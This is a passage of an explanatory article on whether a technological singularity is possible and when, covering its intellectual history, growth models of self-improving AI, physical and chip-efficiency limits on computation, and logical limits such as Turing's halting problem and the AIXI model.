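# Is a technological singularity possible, and when? Physics, self-improving AI and priorities under uncertainty

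## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change far faster than ever before. In the usual account, people build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are good at research, those systems help design better ones, and the better ones complete the next round of research sooner. Decades of progress might then take a few years or less. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and it has become a practical question because the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research.

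### Origins

In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also held that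 human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's AI. He declined to guess what its successors would be like, since machines would be designing them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, but also from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from links between people and computers so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the human brain.

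Vinge argued for the speed-up by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected no singularity, just "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

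The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects this trend to end in a merger of people and computers around 2045. He predicts that people will connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence millions of times, whereas Good's machine would leave human intelligence behind.

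Recent technical work tends to use Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement is a broader term for any process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, whether or not progress accelerates. The philosopher Toby Ord applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. The examples in his *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) show that recursive self-improvement in this sense has already begun.

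### Infinity, speed-up and horizon

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found that many writers mix several of them. Confusing three of these meanings causes the most trouble: a mathematical infinity, a great speed-up, and a point beyond which prediction fails.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero. Near such a point the function may exceed every finite limit. Hardly anybody believes that a technological singularity would be a literal counterpart, a date on which some capability becomes infinite. The only possible exception Sandberg could name was the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) rules out infinite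 computation or memory and speaks of "vast levels" instead. The word has still misled some critics, who take the mathematical meaning to be the claim and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Progress could speed up greatly without becoming infinite or even following a new shape of curve. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old human pace. Writers who expect a speed-up disagree about how abrupt it would be. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, with a starting point people may argue about. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

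The horizon is a limit on what people can know. Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". The harder they tried to extrapolate, the sooner they reached something they could not imagine. He stressed this meaning when he later explained why he chose the word "singularity". He noted that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing there has to be infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change, which makes what lies beyond harder to predict. Kurzweil compares the technological singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that no light from inside can cross.

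People might be able to predict what a mind cleverer than every human would achieve, even if they could not predict how. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the strongest version of the thesis that such a mind would be unpredictable, which he attributed to Vinge. It holds that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as Deep Blue, so nobody can predict what a mind cleverer than every human will do. But someone who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat them. Much also depends on the kind of superiority. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and asked whether a dog's mind at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. The future would be much harder to predict if the machines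 were of the strong kind.

The speed-up and the horizon are compatible in their modest forms but conflict in their bold ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends the present trend in computing to the year 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. That forecast assumes we can predict what lies beyond the horizon. It also assumes that superhuman researchers would not change the trend's pace, which contradicts the intelligence explosion.

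### Why only one kind of growth reaches infinity at a date

The mathematical meaning still matters, because some simple models of self-improving machines produce an infinity. Ord retells one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers in two years, and that AI programs then take over the engineers' work. On computers that are twice as fast, the programs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years, so computing speed passes every finite value before the four years end.

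Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The table compares it with two slower kinds. All three start at 1 and reach 2 after two years, and the hyperbolic column follows the formula 4 ÷ (4 − years).

| Years | Linear: adds 0.5 a year | Exponential: doubles every 2 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
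| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 3.99 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no value |

The columns differ in their doubling times. Under linear growth the doubling times lengthen, so it takes two years to get from 1 to 2, four more to reach 4, and eight more to reach 8. Under exponential growth they stay the same. The exponential column passes a million in year 40, but it is finite on every date, because infinitely many doublings of two years each would take forever. Only the hyperbolic column has doubling times that shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into four years. Such a model has a finite-time singularity, meaning that growth reaches infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil's curves are mostly exponential, and he himself says that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

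No real process could follow the hyperbolic column to its end, because the programs would eventually have to wait for a factory to make the next chip, and that wait cannot shrink to zero. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, but argues that the models can still be useful. Exponential growth describes the early growth of many things that later level off, and a hyperbola might likewise describe AI progress well for a while, across a very large range of capability, before some limit slows it.

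### What would be growing

Computation, or "compute", is the quantity in AI that researchers find easiest to count. A current AI model is a network of simple arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples or practice tasks through the network, scores the output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, then repeats the process many times. For the largest models this can take three months or more. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A model trained once can be copied any number of times, and a company with enough chips can run a great many copies at once, which is why people speak of an AI workforce.

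Training and inference consist mainly of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

These figures are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100. Kurzweil estimates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, after inflation, which is slightly more than four orders of magnitude. The unit can make enormous disagreements look small. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain, which is at most a factor of 1,000, while the conjectures of another minority implied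 that the gap might be ten orders of magnitude, a factor of 10 billion.

AI can advance through better methods as well as more chips, because better methods get the same result with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If one method needs 10²⁵ FLOP and a newer one reaches the same level with 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that triples its computation and finds methods ten times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

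The same multiplication gives the size of the AI workforce. Ord writes that when AI does the research, labour equals compute times efficiency, so doubling the efficiency of a fixed stock of chips doubles the research labour they can supply. Software improvements also feed back quickly, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for this reason.

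Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it is not the same as intelligence. Ord uses the term "labour explosion" for what happens in a model where efficiency soars, and he doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make a system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On tasks with no clear way to score the output, performance might level off however much compute is used.

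### Possible, accelerating, near

Arguments about "the singularity" often conflate three claims: that the laws of nature permit it, that AI which improves AI would make progress accelerate rather than merely continue or die out, and that all this will happen soon. Evidence on the first claim comes from physics and the theory of computation, and evidence on the second comes from measurements of how research responds to extra researchers. Evidence on the third comes from trends and forecasts, which are weaker.

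Someone can believe that a singularity is possible without expecting it soon. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that a singularity is compatible with all known laws of physics, but he was not at all convinced that it would come even by 2300.

One can also accept that a singularity is possible, and even accept an early date for it, without believing that self-improving AI would make progress faster than the existing trend. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Kurzweil in a comment under Aaronson's essay, complaining that Kurzweil gives self-improving AI no role except to maintain the curve of progress he has already drawn. This reading is a little unfair, since Kurzweil does write of an intelligence that improves its own design in "a rapidly accelerating iterative process". But the position is coherent, and many of Kurzweil's forecasts fit it.

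Vinge sketched what the world might look like if acceleration failed. In his scenario, software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in computing power improves software by the same small amount. Large software projects would keep failing, demand for faster chips would fall behind supply, and programs would never become good enough to take over the design of radically new hardware. Physics would still allow a singularity, but the feedback between better hardware and better software would be too weak to produce one.

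In 2008, Yudkowsky believed in the intelligence explosion but refused to say when it would happen, because the timing of progress that depends on fundamental breakthroughs is so hard to predict. He wrote in reply to Aaronson that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five years away.

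## Physical limits on computation and how far today's AI is from them

The human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics permit human-level intelligence in a small volume and on very little power.

This argument extends to machines only if the brain's intelligence comes from physical processes that a manufactured device could reproduce or replace with equivalent ones. For digital computers, this premise is usually supported by the conjecture that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this conjecture widely accepted though not entirely undisputed.

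The physicist Roger Penrose is its best-known opponent. He holds that human understanding, especially in mathematics, goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. He suspects that it depends on undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate, perhaps connected with the collapse of the quantum wave function. His argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, yet mathematicians can see that it is true. The main reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules that govern human thought. A machine that reasons well but sometimes makes mistakes is in the same position as a mathematician.

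Recent results also make Penrose's view less important in practice. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of a famous open problem. A singularity requires only that machines do the work, even if, as Penrose could argue, they understand nothing. And even if he were right about the physics, the brain would still be a physical system, and engineers might one day build devices that use the same effects.

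### Faster, larger and copied minds

If physics permits a mind at the brain's speed, it very probably permits faster ones. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second, while transistors, the switches in a chip, can switch billions of times a second. Suppose a machine needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to reproduce the effect of one firing. At a billion operations a second, it could reproduce a million firings a second, compared with a neuron's hundred. It would think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

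The comparison covers only the steps that must happen in sequence. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and nobody knows how many steps that takes. It also depends on having enough hardware to simulate all the neurons in parallel and enough electricity to run it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the comparison as an illustration of what physics allows, which is fair because the machine would still be ten times as fast as a person even if their estimate were a thousand times too high.

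Machines can also be larger. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a building and have far more working memory than any person. The most important advantage of machines may be that they can be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that each copy of a digital system keeps everything the original learned, and that copies can then share what they learn afterwards, in some designs by averaging the changes to their weights. Copying a system doesn't make it smarter, but the copies could together form an organization that outperforms any individual.

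### Energy, speed, memory and distance

Physics does limit every computer, whatever its design. (Logic and computational complexity impose limits of a different kind.)

Erasing information costs energy. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states before the erasure and one afterwards. The basic laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one, so the difference must survive somewhere, and it ends up as heat in the random motion of molecules. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum:

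E = kT ln 2 for each bit erased

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and a machine running on 20 watts, the power the brain uses, could erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or 6 × 10³³ for each joule of energy in its working parts. Lloyd observes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each one then runs more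 slowly.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, where h is 2πħ. That comes to 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram, a quarter of what the Margolus–Levitin formula gives if all the mass counts as energy. His figure was about the right size, though critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space can store. Quantum uncertainty makes very similar states impossible to tell apart, so a region of radius R containing energy E has a finite number of distinguishable states and can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. If all the energy is mass, this is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius. Sandberg (1999) calculates in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a single hydrogen atom could in theory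 hold about four million bits. The best molecular memory he describes would need around ten atoms per bit, so engineers will run into other obstacles long before this one.

No signal can travel faster than light, which already affects chip design. The clock in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that light travels 16 centimetres during one tick. A faster computer must be smaller, or its parts must work more independently. Sandberg considers the extreme case of a solid ball of diamond, which could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres before its own gravity crushed it. Light would take 65 milliseconds to cross it, or about 120 million ticks of the H100's clock. A machine that size could do an immense amount of computation in parallel, but any step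 that involved the whole machine would be slow.

Heat limits how tightly a computer's parts can be packed. A computer twice as large in every dimension has eight times the volume to produce heat but only four times the surface to shed it. Spreading the parts out makes cooling easier but lengthens the signal delays between them.

### A one-kilogram computer at the limit

Lloyd combined these bounds to calculate the most that a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre box could do. He assumed that it could use all its mass as energy, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². The Margolus–Levitin formula then allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He calculated a memory of 2.1 × 10³¹ bits from the number of distinguishable states of a litre of pure light with the same energy. Each bit could flip almost ten billion times while a signal crossed the box. A laptop of the time performed about 10¹⁰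 operations a second on about 10¹⁰ bits.

No machine made of ordinary matter could come close to the physical limits on computation. Nearly all the energy in a normal computer is stored in the mass of its atoms, and releasing it would turn the machine into radiation at 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Computing with that radiation would also require controlling it precisely.

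Cooling would be just as hopeless, because every computer makes errors and correcting them produces heat. If the box radiated from its whole surface at full temperature, it could shed that heat only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, roughly the entire output of the sun. At that rate, energy equivalent to the machine's own mass would pass through it in less than a nanosecond.

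Compressing the kilogram would not raise the total speed. Compressed as far as possible, it would become a black hole far smaller than a proton. It could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but on only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Signals would cross it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so it would suit calculations whose steps must be done in sequence. It would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

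Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more relevant. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, they would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Ordinary matter cannot flip bits much faster, because the energy required would break chemical bonds. Heat is again the harder constraint. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's formula gives 3 × 10¹⁹ watts. That is more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so such a computer would have to erase almost no bits as it calculated.

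Lloyd calculated that the ultimate laptop would have forty orders of magnitude more computing power than the laptops of the time. Under Moore's law, with computing power doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 250 years. He thought the law was highly unlikely to hold that long, since it is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input always follows from the output, and in principle the operation requires no energy. AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. An output of 0 therefore doesn't reveal which combination produced it, and losing that information releases heat.

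Reversible computing avoids the loss by keeping enough information to undo every step. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes in three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. Passing all three bits through the gate again restores their original values. Engineers can in principle build any calculation out of such gates.

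A long calculation leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would use up the energy saved. The physicist Charles Bennett found the solution in 1973. As the magazine Works in Progress explains in *Computers of the future*, his computer would finish the calculation, copy the answer, and then run the whole process backward. This returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything and recovers the energy for reuse.

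Even reversible computers must release some heat. Correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, and a machine with finite memory must eventually erase old data to make room for new observations. Reversible chips also have to run slowly, because abrupt changes in voltage produce heat. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, calculated the exact relation between heat and speed. In an example she gave to FirstPrinciples, halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power use to a quarter. Two slow chips can then do the work of one fast chip on half the power, though twice as many chips are needed. This could suit AI, because its calculations divide easily among many processors.

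The hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip named Ice River, which used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional chip for the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Its on-chip power supply raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so that part of the energy flows back. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple, using circuits that add or shift numbers, and would aim for competitive performance with a second chip. In April 2026 the analyst Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's chips as proof of concept rather than commercial products. Vaire says on its website that all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but this is only the company's hope. Using 30 percent less energy improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.4,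 and reversible chips would need to be millions of times more efficient than today's chips before Landauer's limit made any difference.

Cooling a chip lowers Landauer's limit, but the total energy used still can't fall below the room-temperature limit once the refrigerator's electricity is counted. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that runs at −269 °C, about 4 kelvin, on an estimated five times the minimum energy. Landauer's limit is 75 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one releases 75 joules outside for each joule it removes at 4 kelvin, so the two factors cancel exactly. Cold chips may still use less energy overall than today's warm ones, which use far more than the minimum.

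### How much today's chips can improve

CMOS, the current way of making chips, will reach its own limit well before Landauer's. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the CMOS limit by adding up the least energy each part of an operation could need.

They began with the energy each transistor needs to switch. A transistor operating at Landauer's limit would be far too unreliable to use, and making it reliable takes one or two orders of magnitude more energy, so they allowed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000.

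Ho and colleagues next considered the wires, which probably use more energy than the transistors in modern chips. Sending a signal requires charging a wire, and the energy needed rises with the wire's length and the square of the voltage. They gave each of these quantities a plausible range, drew random values from the ranges many times, and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

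The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly sixteen times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit ones, so the equivalent ceiling for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. This estimate is very uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take 21 years. In June 2026 IBM presented a manufacturing process it calls sub-1-nanometre, a label for a generation of chips rather than the size of their parts. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the process improves energy efficiency by up to 70 percent over IBM's 2021 technology and could reach the market in about five years. A 200-fold gain would take ten such steps.

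The ceiling would also limit how cheap computation can get. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If automated factories made chips almost free, electricity would become the main expense, and only cheaper power or more efficient chips could lower the price further. The estimate excludes reversible logic, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory, so adopting such technologies could raise the ceiling.

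### Adding up the orders of magnitude

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how much effective compute could grow in total. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The table gives their estimates in orders of magnitude.

| Source of growth | Added | Running total | Basis of the figure |
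|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 | 13 | Mostly judgement |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 | 19 | Physics and a rough conversion |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 24 | Sunlight and a guess about the economy |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | about 9 | 33 | The sun's measured output |

The running totals correspond to different kinds of intelligence explosion. If AI improves only software, there are 13 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. If it also designs better chips, there are 19. If it builds more chips as well, there are 24 on Earth, or 33 using the sun's entire energy output.

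Davidson and colleagues based the software figure on the brain, putting a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. Over thirty years that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. An H100 runs at a similar rate but uses 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20. They compared the brain's total with the training of GPT-6, an OpenAI model that did not yet exist. They guessed that this would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a FLOP were equally useful in both, the brain would learn with five orders of magnitude less computation.

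They then added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is far from ideal. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they take in teaches them little, and evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

This is the weakest number in the table. The ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 million, and no physical law fixes either of them. The figure for a human lifetime also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. If AI designers have to repeat part of that search, the possible gain is smaller. But the estimate covers only training efficiency, and software can improve in other ways too. Genewein and colleagues cite gains in algorithmic efficiency of about threefold a year. At that rate, 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years.

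The chip figure has a firmer basis. Davidson and colleagues used Epoch AI's factor of 200, about two orders of magnitude, as the room for improvement left in current technology. For improvements beyond current technology, they used Landauer's limit, rounded to 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, which they rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above their figure of 10¹³ for chips in early 2025.

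A chip on trend in 2026 gives nearly the same answer. The H100's 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits correspond to about 5.6 × 10¹² at 8 bits, if energy rises with the square of the number of bits. Three more years of doubling every 2.7 years bring this to 1.2 × 10¹³. Landauer's limit is 2.5 million times higher, or 6.4 orders of magnitude. The room left within CMOS shrinks from a factor of 207 to about 96, which is still two orders of magnitude. The Landauer gap overstates the room for ordinary chips, because it ignores the extra energy that reliable switching needs. If we allow for this as Ho and colleagues do, about 4.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude remain. Reversible chips could in principle exceed all these limits.

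To estimate how far chip production could grow, Davidson and colleagues started from their estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. They supposed that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise humanity's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5. Capturing all the sun's light would add another factor of a billion. Astronomers know the sun's output well, but the share of energy people would give to computers is a guess about politics and economics. How fast anyone could build the factories and solar panels is a separate question.

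### What a ceiling does to an explosion

A finite ceiling prevents an explosion from going on forever, but not from starting. In a model of very fast growth, the height of the ceiling hardly affects when growth reaches it. In the hyperbolic example of the previous section, computing speed reaches 100 times its starting value after 3.96 years and 10 trillion times, or 13 orders of magnitude, about two weeks later. If the software estimate were too high by 11 orders of magnitude, growth in this model would stop at a much lower level, but only about two weeks sooner.

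Progress would probably slow before it got near a physical limit, since improvements become harder to find as fewer remain. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns or regulation could slow it long before physical limits do. We also can't infer much from the limits about what an AI below them could achieve. For example, Genewein and colleagues note that knowing the limits does not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

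The number of chips in existence may be the nearest limit on an intelligence explosion, and a shortage could slow one from the start, while computation is still many orders of magnitude from its physical limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this case. Its illustration assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing capacity as human-level AI and that capacity grows at about 25 percent a year. If twice the capacity needed for human-level AI is available when software first allows it, human-level AI arrives without delay, but superintelligence has to wait about 16 years for capacity to grow another fiftyfold. If only three-quarters of the needed capacity is available, human-level AI itself arrives about a year late. Software that needed less computation would shorten the wait.

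## Limits set by logic and computational complexity

Some tasks are impossible for any computer, however fast. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Kurt Gödel had found related limits on proof in 1931. Besides the incompleteness theorem that Penrose used in his argument, Gödel showed that no consistent set of rules for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

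It follows that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it would be a better AI than the present one. But AI companies don't need such a procedure, because they can make progress by finding one good change at a time. They try a change, run the new model on a set of tasks, and keep the change if the scores improve. The theorems also apply to people, who have still been able to improve software for decades.

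The theorems do matter to anyone who wants proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has described a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. It would miss some good changes because it could not prove they would help. A machine that accepted only successors whose reasoning it had proved sound would have to reject any successor that used the same axioms as itself, since it could not prove even that those axioms were consistent. This makes it hard to prove that a chain of self-improving machines will stay safe, but it would not slow developers who are content with tests.

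### AIXI, an upper bound on intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence: logic, computational complexity, physics, the time that real experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, and ignorance. They also describe a theoretical upper bound on intelligence, an imaginary agent called AIXI that one of them, Marcus Hutter, devised.

The bound depends on a way of scoring intelligence. An agent takes actions in some environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. Its Legg–Hutter score is its average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simple ones:

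score = sum over all computable environments of 2⁻ᴷ × V

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, with the same weights of 2⁻ᴷ. Suppose it has seen the digits 010101. A program that repeats "01" forever fits these digits, and so does one that prints "010101" and then only zeros. If the second program is ten bits longer, it starts with 1,024 times less weight, so AIXI strongly expects the pattern to continue. If the next two digits are both zeros, the first hypothesis drops out. At each step, AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining hypotheses.

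Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that reproduces some data requires knowing which candidate programs ever stop. Programs can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation. However, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal increase in intelligence.

The theory of AIXI sets no ceiling on intelligence at the human level. It is otherwise of little use in judging whether a singularity is possible, because it puts no limit on AIXI's computation and doesn't establish how close a machine with finite computing power could come. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large network to predict text approximates the way AIXI predicts, so today's methods might reach superintelligence without a theoretical obstacle. They call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive.

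AIXI is also an odd model for self-improvement because it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. It considers only computable environments, and it is not computable itself. Researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

### Would a superior mind only be faster?

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson draws on Turing's work to argue that no machine could be as far above people as people are above dogs. Very simple machines, with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, cannot do everything a Turing machine can, but no third kind of machine is as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above the simple ones. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in how fast they do it. If people with pencil and paper are past this threshold, a superior mind would differ from ours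 only in speed. Aaronson concludes that we could still understand the history it made by playing it in "extreme slow motion".

The argument depends on the conjecture that Penrose rejects, that Turing machines can simulate every physical process. In his slides *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Aaronson calls this an empirical truth that could have turned out false. A "Zeno's computer", in which each step took half as long as the one before, would refute it. The machine would fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, like the doublings in Solomonoff's model, so it could solve the halting problem by running a program to see whether it stopped. The physical limit on computing speed rules out such a machine, because the energy needed would double at every step.

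However, a difference in speed is in practice a difference in kind when nobody could live long enough to see the slower process finish. A person could in principle run a large language model by hand. If the model needed a trillion arithmetic steps for each word and the person did one step a second, the first word would take about 32,000 years. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives the example of an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. The ant might come to understand human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and no such ant will ever exist.

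Still, Aaronson's argument is somewhat persuasive where a result is easier to check than to find. A mathematician may need only an afternoon to follow a proof that took years to discover, and people might likewise keep up with a much faster mind by checking its results.

### Naam's argument from rising difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the size of its input, n. Doubling the input quadruples the work if it grows as n², while adding a single item doubles the work if it grows as 2ⁿ. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in time limited by a fixed power of n. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

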